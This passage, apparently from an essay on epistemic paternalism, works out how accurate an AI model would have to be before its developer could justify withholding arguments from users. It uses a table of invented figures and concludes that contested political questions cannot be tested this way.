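Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires a benefit to be "highly likely" but gives no figure. Suppose it means at least 90%. Interference mainly affects users who would otherwise have disagreed with the assistant, so the assistant must be right in at least 90% of disagreements, which is odds of 9:1. If users are right 80% of the time (odds of 4:1) and their errors are independent of the assistant's, the assistant's overall odds of being right must be at least 9 × 4 = 36:1, an accuracy of about 97.3%.

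The table applies the same calculation to three topics, with invented figures.

| Topic | Users right by themselves | Assistant right | Assistant right in disagreements | Meets a 90% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two common drugs are safe together | 50% | 96% | 96% | Yes |
| Whether a supplement works | 60% | 90% | 86% | No |
| Local voting rules | 80% | 79% | 48% | No |

The assistant's average accuracy on these topics is 88%, but a developer could not use that average to decide where the assistant may interfere. That decision also depends on who is asking. If pharmacists are right about drug combinations 95% of the time, the same assistant is right in only about 56% of its disagreements with them.

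A developer would have to measure these figures on the kinds of questions where it planned to interfere, in each language it served. If the assistant was right in 29 disagreements in a row, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is right in more than 90% of them, because at a rate of 90% the chance of such a run is slightly under 5%. At the accuracies in the first calculation, finding 29 disagreements would take roughly 135 questions. The developer would need to repeat the test when the model or the facts changed. It would also need to keep showing the full answer to some users, so that it could still measure how well they judge without its help.

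Testing an AI's accuracy requires questions with known answers. Testers can look up a drug interaction or wait for an election result, but they have no established answer on whether a country admits too many immigrants or whether the benefits of a pandemic closure outweighed its harms. A developer can check individual facts bearing on these questions, but it can't show that leaving out an argument brings people closer to the truth.
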